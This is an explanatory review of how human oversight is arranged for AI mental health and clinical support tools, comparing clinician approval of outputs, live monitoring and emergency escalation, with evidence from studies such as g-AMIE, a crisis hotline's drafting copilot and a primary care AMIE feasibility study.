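# Human Oversight in AI Mental Health and Clinical Support Tools: Continuous Involvement Compared with Emergency Backup

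## What separates an integrated human role from a backup role?

AI tools for mental health and clinical work include chatbots and coaching apps that patients use themselves, programs that draft messages for counsellors, and software that advises clinicians about a patient. Human oversight means that a person can check, correct or stop what the software does. Developers arrange it in two main ways. In an integrated role, a person routinely approves, edits or watches the tool's output. In a backup role, the tool runs on its own, and a person is brought in only after a defined trigger, such as a sign of suicidal thinking.

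Suppose a man using a support app types late one evening, "I haven't slept properly for a week and I don't see the point of any of it." In an app where a counsellor must approve each reply, the software drafts an answer and holds it for her to review. She sees that the draft gives sensible advice about caffeine and screens but ignores the second half of his message. She replaces it with a message asking him directly whether he has had thoughts of suicide. If no counsellor is on shift, he has to wait for a reply, perhaps until morning.

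In an app where humans serve as backup, he gets an answer within seconds that no human has read. A separate program called a safety classifier checks the conversation for risks that need a human. If it finds one, the app displays a crisis line and alerts a clinician, who telephones him. This handoff from software to a person is usually called escalation. If the classifier scores the message as ordinary tiredness, the caffeine advice stands and nobody at the company knows what he wrote. The counsellor in the other app could also have approved the caffeine advice at the end of a long shift.

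Many newer tools write their replies with a large language model, which Stade, Stirman and colleagues explained in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (2024) is a computational model of how probable a sequence of words is. Engineers train it to predict words in enormous amounts of text, then fit it to a task with written instructions or further examples. The model composes each reply afresh. Older mental health chatbots followed rules and used prewritten text, so their developers could manage most of the risk by writing carefully. Nobody can fully anticipate a language model's replies at the design stage, as Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues point out in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026). A clinician can read a script once before launch, but somebody has to read generated replies as they come or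 accept that some will go out unread.

Clinical decision support is software for clinicians. The US government's health IT website, on its page *Clinical Decision Support*, defines it as a digital tool that provides timely, person-specific information to improve care. A typical example estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts ward staff. The patient usually never sees the output, so the relevant timing question is whether a clinician acts before the output affects care. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* reports that radiologists most often oversee AI by reviewing and editing its findings before they enter the official record.

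US law assumes an integrated human role for some of these tools. The Food and Drug Administration explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that a 2016 statute exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition of the exemption, quoted in the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the professional can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it.

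### Five questions

A human role is integrated if the person takes part routinely, in every draft or every conversation, and a backup if the person waits for an event that designers defined in advance. How much protection either arrangement can give depends on whether the person acts before or after the patient sees the output, what they are allowed to do, who they are, and how quickly they must act.

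*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a general framework for oversight, describes a loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk and then decide whether to override an output, halt the system or do nothing. Overseers of mental health tools may also edit a draft, phone the patient or restore access after a pause. The overseer may be a treating therapist, who knows the patient's history but may be in session with someone else when the alert arrives, or a counsellor on call for the company, who can pick up the phone at once but has only the transcript to go on. One person can also hold more than one role, as when a radiologist uses a diagnostic system, overrides it on a particular scan and reports the pattern of errors.

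| | Review before release | Live monitoring | Backup role | Sample review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the person in | Every output of a defined kind | Every conversation, while it runs | A trigger set in advance | A reading schedule |
| Before or after the patient sees the output | Before | As it appears, or just after | Usually after | After, often long after |
| What they may do | Approve, edit, reject | Correct, stop, take over | Contact the patient, assess risk, summon help, restore access | Change instructions and thresholds for later users |
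| Who they are | Treating clinician or counsellor | Clinician or trained counsellor on duty | On-call clinician or treating therapist | Clinicians doing quality work |
| How quickly they must act | Within the wait a patient will tolerate | Seconds | Minutes | No deadline for the patient concerned |

Live monitoring counts as an integrated role because a person watches the conversation from the first line and does not depend on a classifier to alert them. It still looks a little like a backup, since replies go out without anyone's approval.

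Sample review fits neither role well. Clinicians routinely read a chosen fraction of conversations, but the patient has already received the reply, so any correction helps someone else. This is "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which people supervise the system as a whole through samples, flagged cases and quality scores without approving individual outputs.

Real products mix these designs. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe an AI coach that clients of the US company Grow Therapy use between therapy sessions. When a second language model detects a serious danger, the software pauses the conversation and notifies the treating therapist, who decides whether to restore access, while other clinicians read a selection of conversations afterwards. The therapist is a backup as far as the coaching replies go, but once the software has paused,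 the client cannot resume without her decision. (Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it and one collaborates with it on research.)

### "Human-in-the-loop"

"Human-in-the-loop", the most familiar name for human oversight, is used for both roles. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), who list a digital therapeutics company among their affiliations, use it in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* to mean bringing in licensed clinicians when the tool meets a need or crisis outside its competence. They apply it to Sona, a chatbot that talks to users on its own and alerts counsellors to signs of suicidal thinking; the counsellors began trying to reach the user about 11 minutes after an alert, on average. Scult and colleagues use the same term for expert review of every output, which they reject as unworkable at scale. They call their own design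 human-on-the-loop.

Yet the two products handle emergencies in much the same way. Software detects a danger, shows crisis resources and notifies a clinician. If a clinic asked both companies whether they kept a human in the loop, one would say yes and the other would say no.

Part of the difficulty comes from the phrase "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three traditions that have since been conflated. In aviation, the human in the loop is a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it is someone who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, it is someone whose interactions help train the model further. A clinician who supervises a chatbot may be doing any or all of these.

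Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define human roles by their causal part in a process rather than by their position relative to a loop. A person is in the loop, acting as a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective output without them. A person is on the loop, acting as a switch, if the process produces outputs by default and they can prevent, change or override one. Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with an old scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The scale treats this as one more step towards autonomy, but Baum and Laux see a change in the kind of role the human has, because silence blocks the action at level 5 and permits it at level 6.

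In the sleepless man's case, the counsellor who must press "send" is a gate and the clinician on call is a switch. This distinction differs from the one between integrated and backup roles. Somebody who watches every conversation live is a switch in their terms but still holds an integrated role, because nothing has to go wrong before that person is present. Both distinctions are worth keeping, since the first determines whether a reply can go out without a human and the second determines whether a human is there when nobody has raised an alarm.

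A mandatory sign-off guarantees little oversight. On Baum and Laux's definition, it makes the signer a human in the loop "however routine" the endorsement, so a counsellor who approves forty drafts without reading them qualifies. But they insist that being in this position is not enough, and that the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to intervene. They also ask whether the human forms a judgement independently of the machine or through it, which matters for drafting tools in particular. Although the software records the same click either way, a counsellor who reads the user's message and makes up her mind before opening the draft can act as an independent check, while one who starts from the draft may not be able to.

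### Stages and configurations

Much of the current vocabulary for AI oversight in mental health comes from Stade and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed three stages based on a scheme from the car industry. The proposal is not based on a trial. In the assistive stage ("machine in the loop"), software does small jobs for the therapist, as a lane-departure warning does for a driver. In the collaborative stage ("human in the loop"), software does most of the work while a person supervises and overrides it as needed. In the fully autonomous stage, it delivers care without a provider's direct oversight.

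In cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, an AI tool could be assistive, collaborative or autonomous. An assistive tool collects last week's sleep diary by chatting with the patient, which saves time in the session. A collaborative tool summarises the diary, explains why the patient should restrict time in bed and proposes a sleep schedule. The therapist reviews and tailors all of this before discussing it with the patient. An autonomous tool delivers the entire course of treatment. A collaborative tool's drafts may save little time if they need heavy correction, and busy therapists may fail to check them, especially if their caseloads grow because they have AI assistance. An autonomous tool could miss a suicide risk.

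The collaborative stage in this scheme includes both a therapist who edits a message before sending it and a provider who watches a chatbot and takes over when needed, although only the therapist has to act before a message goes out. The scheme also has no obvious place for the backup role. A chatbot that works alone but can summon a clinician has more supervision than the autonomous stage describes and much less than the collaborative stage requires.

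In *AI Agents Are Coming*, Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026) reject the comparison with cars. They argue that psychotherapy is less formally specified than driving and harder to score against stable measures, and that full autonomy may not be the right goal for it. Their own taxonomy ranks what a system can do on five levels, from answering static knowledge tests to conducting a whole therapy. A level 3 system can keep a treatment coherent over several weeks but needs continuous human oversight. At level 4, a human steps in only occasionally, for crises, ethical questions and atypical cases. They call this level "therapist-in-the-loop", a phrase that meant steady supervision in 2024 but here describes something close to a backup role.

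For hospitals, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, distinguish four configurations by what happens to the output:

- **Silent:** the tool runs on current patients and logs its outputs, but the people making decisions never see them. A hospital can test a sepsis model this way before relying on it.
- **Human-in-the-loop:** staff review each output and decide whether and how to use it, as with a drafted reply to a patient's message.
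- **Human-on-the-loop:** the tool acts first and staff look afterwards, at selected or escalated cases. Their example is a conversational system that makes routine contact with patients.
- **Automated:** the tool does the task at scale and passes on cases under escalation rules that the hospital has already established, for instance when abstracting charts.

Under these definitions, Sona is human-on-the-loop or automated, regardless of the label it was given. Both configurations include the backup role, and they differ mostly in how far the hospital has already tested its escalation rules. Poursoltan and colleagues also state that the four configurations are not necessarily a sequence and that staff review may remain the right long-term arrangement for many applications. That is a useful corrective to numbered stages, which make the human role look temporary.

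The configuration also limits what a hospital can learn. Staff who review drafts leave a record of edits, rejections and time spent, although few edits may mean either that the software was accurate or that the reviewer barely looked. Once the tool acts first, most cases no longer produce that record. The hospital then has to search the conversations that nobody flagged to find out whether the escalation rules missed any that needed a person.

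### How often chatbots have had continuing oversight

The best available count comes from a scoping review by Olisaeloka and colleagues at the University of British Columbia. They searched seven databases and search engines, most recently in July 2025, and screened 1,899 records down to 21 studies of purpose-built generative chatbots from eleven countries. They cite four studies for continuing human oversight, plus one in which a health service had built the chatbot into its care. On a more generous count, seven of the 21 had some human involvement, and the review reports that most of the others had no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot.

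Including ComPeer, a peer-support chatbot for stressed students in China, is generous because the research team only stayed in contact with participants. In the other six tools, people monitored the conversations. Clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies to people with depression, anxiety and eating disorders, and trained counsellors supervised VCounselor's replies in real time. Therapists controlled ExpandXR, which stages augmented-reality exposure therapy for first responders with post-traumatic stress disorder, and could change the intensity or end the scenario. Limbic Care ran inside group therapy in the UK's National Health Service, where clinicians constantly monitored it for harmful responses. Moderators monitored Clare R and Emohaa conversations and reviewed flagged content.

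Nearly all of this oversight is live monitoring or checks of flagged content. The review does not describe any of the seven as holding a reply until a person had approved it, which is what many people picture when they hear "human in the loop." Commercial products may differ, since the review covers only peer-reviewed studies in English and acknowledges that proprietary systems are under-represented. Some of the oversight may also have been part of the research project and ended with it.

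Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that chatbots combining technical safeguards, crisis protocols and human involvement appeared to be safer than simpler ones. The evidence for this is thin, because only two of the 21 studies reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined what an adverse event was. Olisaeloka and colleagues call staff review of conversations an ideal way to manage crises, but judge that manual review of every interaction is unlikely to scale. They suggest that software that sorts conversations by risk and sends the worrying ones to a person is more feasible.

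## How does it work when a clinician must approve what the AI says?

In review before release, a clinician must approve the AI's output before the patient sees it. Developers have built this in two ways. In one, the AI conducts the whole consultation and a physician approves the advice at the end. Google tested this design in 2025 with actors playing patients. In the other, a counsellor conducts the conversation and asks the AI for a draft when she wants one. Counsellors at a crisis hotline in India have used this design with real clients since March 2025.

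### An interview with the advice held back

Health systems generally require a licensed professional to take responsibility for telling a patient what is wrong and what to do about it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a chatbot designed around that requirement, called g-AMIE. It is a "guardrailed" version of AMIE, Google's experimental AI for medical consultations. It interviews patients by text but must not give them individual medical advice. Its designers define such advice as a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or any recommendation tailored to the patient, whether for a drug, a test, a referral or a change of habits.

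A consultation runs in five steps:

1. A language model interviews the patient about the main complaint, other symptoms and medical history. Once it has a first list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help to choose between them. It finishes by summarising what the patient has told it, inviting corrections and explaining that a physician will see the transcript.
2. Throughout the interview, a second model called the guardrail agent reads each reply before the patient does. If it finds individual advice, it rewrites the reply. It has three attempts at most, because the patient is waiting.
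3. Another model writes up the case as a SOAP note, a standard medical format with sections for what the patient reports, what someone has measured, the likely diagnosis and the plan. It then drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps.
4. A physician opens the case on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. She can edit every section of the note and the message.
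5. She either releases the message or sends a standard one asking the patient to come back for a follow-up consultation.

The physician does not have to be present for the interview, so the patient can start talking immediately but has to wait for an answer. Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight. Nobody approves the AI's replies during the interview. The guardrail agent is the only check on them, and it looks for medical advice, not every kind of bad reply. A patient who mentions chest pain or a plan to end his life in step 1 needs to reach a person before step 4.

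Some commercial services already work in a similar way. Vedadi and colleagues mention K Health, an online primary care service whose chatbot interviews patients and proposes diagnoses and treatments. Licensed clinicians review the transcripts and deal with patients directly, and the service issues no prescription without a physician's explicit review.

### Sixty simulated consultations

To test g-AMIE, Vedadi and colleagues ran a randomised simulation modelled on the practical exams that medical students take. A specialist laboratory wrote 60 scenarios, only half of which concerned conditions that UK guidance expects a physician assistant to handle independently. Actors played each scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers, 20 in each group, had to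 follow g-AMIE's rule against giving individual advice and write the same kind of note and message.

Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years in practice, then reviewed the cases in the cockpit. They did not know whether a person or an AI had conducted the interview, and were told to act as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. Nineteen other physicians rated the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and the paper lists all its authors as Alphabet employees.

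| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Reviewing physician released the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Correct diagnosis in first place (scored by software) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer's edits left the diagnosis no better | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
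| Favourable rating for the case as a whole, after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE's lapses were mild. In one, it told a patient that a more detailed log of his blood pressure would be helpful. The raters found no case in which it had definitely given medical advice, against 15% of the early-career physicians' cases. One of those physicians told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that he would order blood work and that the dose needed adjusting, before any reviewer had seen the case. But only one rater judged each conversation, and the line is hard to draw. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from older AI consultations, they agreed on 80% of them.

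g-AMIE outscored the human interviewers, which is weak evidence that it would interview patients better than they would in a clinic. Physicians normally explain and advise during an interview, but here they had to avoid doing so, type everything, and work without any training in the new arrangement. Vedadi and colleagues call the workflow AI-centric and warn against reading the scores as a measure of how clinicians perform.

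The claimed saving in physician time is also uncertain. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study, but nobody timed the two arrangements side by side. The figure also excludes any follow-up consultations the reviewer requests, which would take more physician time. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on those of the human interviewers, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer.

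### The physicians' edits

Physicians' edits rarely improved g-AMIE's diagnoses, even though mandatory approval is meant to let physicians catch the AI's mistakes. Raters who compared the diagnoses before and after editing found that they improved in four of 60 scenarios, stayed about the same in 43 and got worse in 13. The same physicians improved the diagnosis more often when they edited notes written by people, in 12 of the early-career physicians' cases and 10 of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'.

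Messages to patients fared little better. In 43.3% of the g-AMIE scenarios, the raters judged that the physician had not edited the message appropriately.

Across the three groups, the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they read. They added missing tests and urgent referrals, removed details that the interviewer had made up or misremembered, and shortened g-AMIE's notes. Their edits tended to improve the follow-up arrangements but worsen the choice of tests, where g-AMIE was already strong. Some of the shortening may have lowered their scores, because they often deleted g-AMIE's explanation for favoring one diagnosis over another, which a busy physician might think unnecessary but a rater might want.

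Another explanation is statistical. g-AMIE's sets of diagnoses started with higher scores than the others, and when a set scores near the top of the scale, most changes can only lower its score. But g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was wrong in nearly a fifth of scenarios, so the reviewers did have errors to correct.

The simulation probably made the physicians look worse than they would in practice. Every scenario had a correct answer fixed in advance, and the reviewers had to find it using only a transcript and a note. They could not call the patient to ask another question. A physician who knows her patients might also know that one never complains, or that he stopped taking his tablets last year, but the patients here were actors whose scripts did not include that kind of knowledge.

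The unfamiliar workflow also added noise. The reviewers had no training in it, and the cockpit did not specify whether the setting was an emergency department or a family practice. A reviewer who assumed one and a rater who assumed the other could disagree about the right plan without either being wrong. In interviews afterwards, reviewers said they had edited for several readers, including the patient, the next clinician and billing staff, while the raters were scoring clinical quality.

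These are fair reasons to expect physicians to do better in a real clinic, but none is evidence that they would. Other features of the trial favoured the reviewers. They knew that researchers would examine their decisions. They also did not know which cases came from an AI, although they would in a clinic, so the trial could not detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement should have led to rejecting it.

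A developer therefore cannot assume that a physician's approval makes an AI's diagnoses more accurate, but approval may still be useful for narrower reasons. Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewers consistently corrected invented details. Such an error could matter a great deal. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A clinic might also want the physician mainly to catch rare, dangerous mistakes, and 60 scenarios are too few to show how often she would catch them.

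### A counsellor who asks for drafts

g-AMIE depends on separating questions from advice, which is much harder to do in counselling. Take the man who wrote to a support app that he had not slept for a week and did not see the point. Under g-AMIE's rule, the software could ask how long he had been sleeping badly and whether he had thought about suicide. The tip about caffeine, however, is a recommended change of habits, so it would have to wait for a clinician, and so would a breathing exercise chosen for him. In counselling, much of the conversation is itself the treatment, which leaves the software with little that it may say alone. Someone in crisis also cannot wait until a physician gets round to reading the transcript.

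The Indian hotline avoids both problems by having a counsellor run the conversation from the start. The Vandrevala Foundation offers free counselling over WhatsApp at all hours, and in March 2025 it added an AI "copilot" to the counsellors' chat screen. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examines how they used it. A counsellor reads what the client has written and, if she wants help, requests a draft. The draft appears in a separate panel, written to fit the hotline's training guidelines, and she can send it unchanged, edit it or discard it. She can also ignore the copilot for the whole shift. More than 200 counsellors had access to it, and it has supported over a million of their messages.

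The hotline counsellor approves a draft simply by pressing send. She already knows the client's story when the draft appears, whereas g-AMIE's reviewer first learns about the patient from a transcript and the AI's summary. But the counsellor may be handling several chats at once, with each client expecting a prompt reply.

To see what counsellors changed in the copilot's drafts, Pham and colleagues collected the 94,209 messages that 108 counsellors sent while using it over seven months. They excluded 70.5% because the counsellor had either rejected the draft or sent it almost word for word, which left 27,778 messages with substantial edits. A language model sorted these edits by type, and the researchers checked a random sample of its labels.

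The most common edit, made in about 55% of these messages, was to remove a question. In one example, the draft sympathised with a client who felt blamed all the time, then asked what the client would like to talk about next. The edited version kept only the sympathy. These edits seem to reflect clinical judgement about how quickly to move the conversation along. Counsellors whom the researchers observed often cut or softened early questions to let the client lead, and others complained that the copilot suggested coping techniques too soon.

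Counsellors also removed expressions of empathy in about a third of the edited messages and added them in only 7.5%, even though empathetic wording was the benefit they most often volunteered in the survey. Perhaps they found such wording useful but thought the copilot produced too much of it. They reworded questions in about a quarter of the edited messages and made 16.5% more specific, for instance by telling a client that they had read his earlier messages.

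The 70.5% that Pham and colleagues set aside combines drafts that counsellors rejected with drafts they sent nearly unchanged, so it is impossible to say how many went to clients as the AI wrote them. A counsellor who rejects a draft has clearly judged it, but one who sends it nearly unchanged may barely have read it.

### Relief, and worry about lost skill

Pham and colleagues surveyed the 69 counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, and 56 responded. All but one of them rated it helpful or extremely helpful, about 80% agreed that it made them more efficient, and 79% agreed that it reduced their stress. The survey recorded counsellors' impressions and didn't time their work. It went out within about three months of the launch, the hotline's leadership helped with recruitment, and it excluded counsellors who had tried the copilot briefly and given it up. One of the researchers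 works for the Vandrevala Foundation, and several others declare jobs at or shares in health or technology companies.

The 20 counsellors the team interviewed gave a more mixed account. Fourteen described the copilot catching something they had missed. One said a draft had drawn her attention to the absence of a client's husband, which changed her whole view of the case. So the AI's draft can also correct the counsellor's reading of the client. Most interviewees also said they turned to the copilot when they were overloaded, which is probably when a counsellor has the least attention to spare for checking a draft.

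Counsellors disagreed about how much the copilot helped in the most serious cases. In the survey's open questions, 19.6% named suicide and self-harm as the area where it helped most, while 14.3% said it helped least there. Six of the seven counsellors with more than three years' experience agreed that it helped them keep clients physically safe, compared with nine of the 20 with less than six months' experience. One experienced counsellor, who often handles three clients at a time, valued its suggestions for extra safety checks. A newer one, who takes one client at a time, said that in a high-risk case he could write a better reply himself instead of waiting for the copilot.

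Nearly 70% of survey respondents agreed that the copilot had improved their skills, while 11 of the 20 interviewees worried that it would erode them. Both could be right, because a trainee can learn good phrasing from a draft without learning to find the words alone. One interviewee feared that relying on the copilot would leave him unprepared when he moved from text to phone calls, and another avoided it altogether because she wanted to learn the work herself. Pham and colleagues did not test anyone's skill without the copilot, but they cite medical research linking routine AI assistance with a decline in unassisted performance.

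Eighteen of the 20 interviewees raised authenticity. "They're still not my sentences," said one, who was unsure whether he had been completely authentic with the client. Only 10.7% of survey respondents mentioned authenticity, but they had to bring it up unprompted. In the interviews, the researchers counted a theme as present if any one of three coders saw it. The true level of concern is presumably between the two figures.

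Volunteers at Shout, a text-based crisis service, voiced a similar unease in *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* when they considered a possible AI version of their own work. Some thought software could imitate warmth, but that the imitation would undermine a texter's sense of emotional safety. They were discussing an AI that talks to clients directly, so their objection applies less clearly to a draft that a counsellor reads, edits and chooses to send.

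### Clients who ask whether they are talking to an AI

Before the Indian hotline introduced the copilot, some clients already suspected that they were talking to an AI. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 75,777 conversations that human counsellors had conducted without AI between May 2024 and March 2025. Clients suspected an AI in 1,157 of them (1.5%), and the share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Of these clients, 250 said outright that they wanted a human and two said that they would prefer an AI, while most of the rest expressed no clear preference.

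Clients tended to become suspicious after unanswered questions, repetitive or impersonal replies, and long delays. Counsellors under pressure can cause all of these without AI, particularly when they have several chats open and a standard safety script to get through. Some clients may also have been reacting to the automated greeting that opens many of the hotline's conversations. In interviews for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, young people with suicidal thoughts similarly described some human counsellors' texts as robotic or poorly tailored to them. A drafting tool could help overstretched counsellors reply faster and more personally, but it could also make their replies more repetitive, since repetition was the fault the hotline's counsellors most often found in the copilot.

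Clients seemed to respond better when the counsellor reassured them that there was a person at the other end. Counsellors did this in 975 conversations, and more than half of those clients became less suspicious, while another 28% moved on. In the other 182 conversations, the counsellor steered the discussion back to the client's problem without answering, and 52% of those clients pressed the point, left or became frustrated. Shah and colleagues did not assign the responses at random, so counsellors may have avoided the question more often in conversations that were already going badly.

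The copilot makes it harder for counsellors to tell clients plainly that they are not talking to an AI. In the earlier conversations, one counsellor truthfully told a client, "I assure you; this is not ai!" A counsellor who has just sent an AI's draft with one question removed can truthfully say that she is human and has read every word, but she can no longer give quite the same assurance. Fourteen of the 20 counsellors in the later interviews said they used the copilot less after clients had asked whether they were an AI.

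### Whether drafts improve the support

An earlier experiment gives some reason to think that AI suggestions can improve what a supporter writes. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022; journal version 2023) tested a writing aid called HAILEY with 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online platform where people support one another. Each volunteer had a short lesson in empathy and then wrote replies to ten real posts. A randomly chosen group could also ask HAILEY for suggestions.

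HAILEY suggests changes to what the supporter has already written. If someone types "Don't worry!" to a person under stress at work, it might suggest replacing that with "It must be a real struggle!" or adding a question about whether the person has talked to their boss. The supporter can accept a suggestion with a click, reword it or ignore it. Supporters have to think of their own reply before seeing the AI's suggestions, which makes it easier for them to form an independent judgement than if they were given a complete draft.

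Software trained to recognise expressed empathy gave the assisted replies an average score of 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 6, 19.6% higher than the 1.48 it gave the unassisted ones. When other TalkLife users compared replies, they found the assisted one more empathic 47% of the time and the unassisted one 37%. Supporters who said they found the task difficult gained most. Few supporters relied entirely on HAILEY. Of the 116 whose habits Sharma and colleagues could classify, under 3% asked for suggestions on every post and always used them, while 22% never asked.

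The trial provides little evidence about crisis work. Sharma and colleagues removed posts about suicide and self-harm and ran the study away from the live platform, so nobody in distress received the replies. A reply can score higher on empathy without helping the person who needed it. The hotline's counsellors may have had this in mind when they so often deleted the copilot's expressions of empathy.

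Pham and colleagues cite earlier work at the same hotline in which counsellors using its own copilot provided better counselling on 23 separate measures. They describe that work in one sentence, without giving the study's design or the size of the gains, so it is weak evidence. Their own study did not measure client outcomes, such as whether clients felt better, stayed longer in the conversation or trusted the counsellor more. It also did not compare the copilot with an AI working alone.

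Pham and colleagues conclude from the counsellors' enthusiasm that asking people to approve complete drafts may improve efficiency but reduce the engagement that justifies having a human there. They suggest that the software could offer smaller pieces, such as a safety reminder or a single sentence, or that hotlines could limit how often a counsellor may use it in one conversation. HAILEY offered smaller suggestions like these, but nobody has yet compared the two designs in conversations with clients in crisis.

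### Writing the role down

The phrase "a clinician approves the output" could describe either g-AMIE or the hotline, and it omits most of what determines whether the approval is useful. Judging by what went well and badly in these two cases, a written specification needs to settle at least eight points.

1. What needs approval. The specification should define the kind of output that the software must hold back and give borderline examples, since even trained raters disagreed about what counts as individual advice. For a drafting tool the rule can be simpler, because every message needs a person to send it.

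2. Who approves, and after what training. The document should name the profession and level of experience required and say who answers for the result, within whatever the local law demands. It should also provide practice on cases with planted errors, which would show whether a reviewer can find them before real patients depend on it.

3. What the approver sees. The ten physicians who helped to design g-AMIE's cockpit wanted the full transcript and a familiar note format. Reviewers who later used it asked for the clinical setting to appear on screen and for bullet points in place of long paragraphs. A counselling tool should likewise keep the client's own words in view beside the draft.

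4. What the approver may do. Reviewers of g-AMIE found the choice between sending the message and asking for another consultation too narrow. They wanted to be able to ring the patient, order tests or call an ambulance. At the hotline, the essential power is to discard the draft and write something else, without having to justify it.

5. How much work one person may take on, and how long a patient may wait. This means a maximum number of cases per hour or of simultaneous chats, and a rule for what happens when nobody is free. If the AI talks to patients before the review, there must be a separate, faster route for anyone who reveals an emergency.

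6. What the organisation records. It should count separately the drafts that clinicians send unchanged, edit and reject, and note how long each stayed open. Independent clinicians should also compare a sample of outputs before and after editing, as the g-AMIE raters did, because a large number of edits does not prove that they were improvements.

7. What patients know. The Social Science Research Council recounts the public outcry after Koko, a peer-support platform, used a language model to rewrite messages without the informed consent of the people seeking help. Patients should learn at the start what the AI does and what a person checks. Counsellors need an agreed, truthful answer for the client who asks whether they are an AI.

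8. When clinicians work without the AI. A hotline might have trainees write their own replies for the first few months, or have every counsellor do some shifts unaided, with a supervisor reading a few of those conversations. If their unaided work gets worse, they are also becoming less able to judge the drafts.

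## Can a person who watches every conversation catch the AI's mistakes?

Live monitoring spares patients the wait for a clinician's approval, but it protects them only if the person watching notices when something goes wrong. Researchers have tried close monitoring with real patients in a Boston primary care clinic and in a trial of a therapy chatbot.

### A physician behind every chat

The Boston study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested AMIE, the Google system from which g-AMIE derives. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with urgent care appointments completed a text chat with it up to five days before they saw a clinician. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients directly what might be wrong with them, worded tentatively as possibilities to discuss at the appointment.

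One of seven board-certified internists watched each chat from beginning to end over a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The physician stayed out of sight, with instructions to interrupt in any of four circumstances:

1. There was an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
2. The patient showed significant emotional distress related to the AI.
3. The physician saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
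4. The patient asked to stop.

As soon as the chat ended, the physician spoke to the patient on the same call, addressed any concerns and corrected anything AMIE had got wrong.

The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats. They made remarks to three patients, during or at the end of the chat. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. Only the third remark corrected a mistake by the AI, which had told a patient that the date of a past operation was in the future.

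Other physicians later rated the transcripts and found few serious faults. They rated AMIE's questions about past medical history unfavourably in two cases, family history in four and medication in one. This is some evidence that the supervisors had not missed many bad conversations, although several people served as both supervisors and raters (never for the same patient).

AMIE was less reliable at diagnosing patients than at treating them politely. When Brodeur and colleagues checked patients' records eight weeks after the appointment, AMIE's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 56% of 98 cases, and in ten cases the final diagnosis was not on its list. The supervisors could hardly have known this at the time, because in nearly half the cases a test confirmed the diagnosis. A person watching a chat can catch a wrong date, a missed warning sign or a dangerous instruction, but may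 not be able to tell a plausible wrong diagnosis from a correct one.

The patients were also at lower risk than average. Clinic staff had decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health, because earlier simulations had not validated AMIE for psychiatric problems. One patient who had booked for another reason still turned out during the chat to want help with a mental health concern, and the researchers excluded that patient too. A service that screens people by their stated reason for coming should expect to miss some cases like this.

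Alphabet funded the study, and many of its authors work for Google. The patients also knew that a physician was watching. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed how the patients behaved, for instance by discouraging them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online.

### What zero in a hundred can rule out

A study can record no safety stops because the system is very safe or because the study included too few chats for a rare problem to occur. To see how large the true rate could be, suppose that a fraction *p* of all such chats would need a stop and that chats are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

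If one chat in 100 needed a stop, a study of 100 chats would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of recording no stops. If three in 100 did, the chance would be just under 5%, the level at which statisticians conventionally begin to doubt that luck explains a result. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a rate of 2.95%, which the "rule of three" approximates by dividing three by the number of cases.

Even with zero stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 3% of those would be about 44. Researchers would need about 3,000 chats without a stop to bring the upper limit down to one in 1,000.

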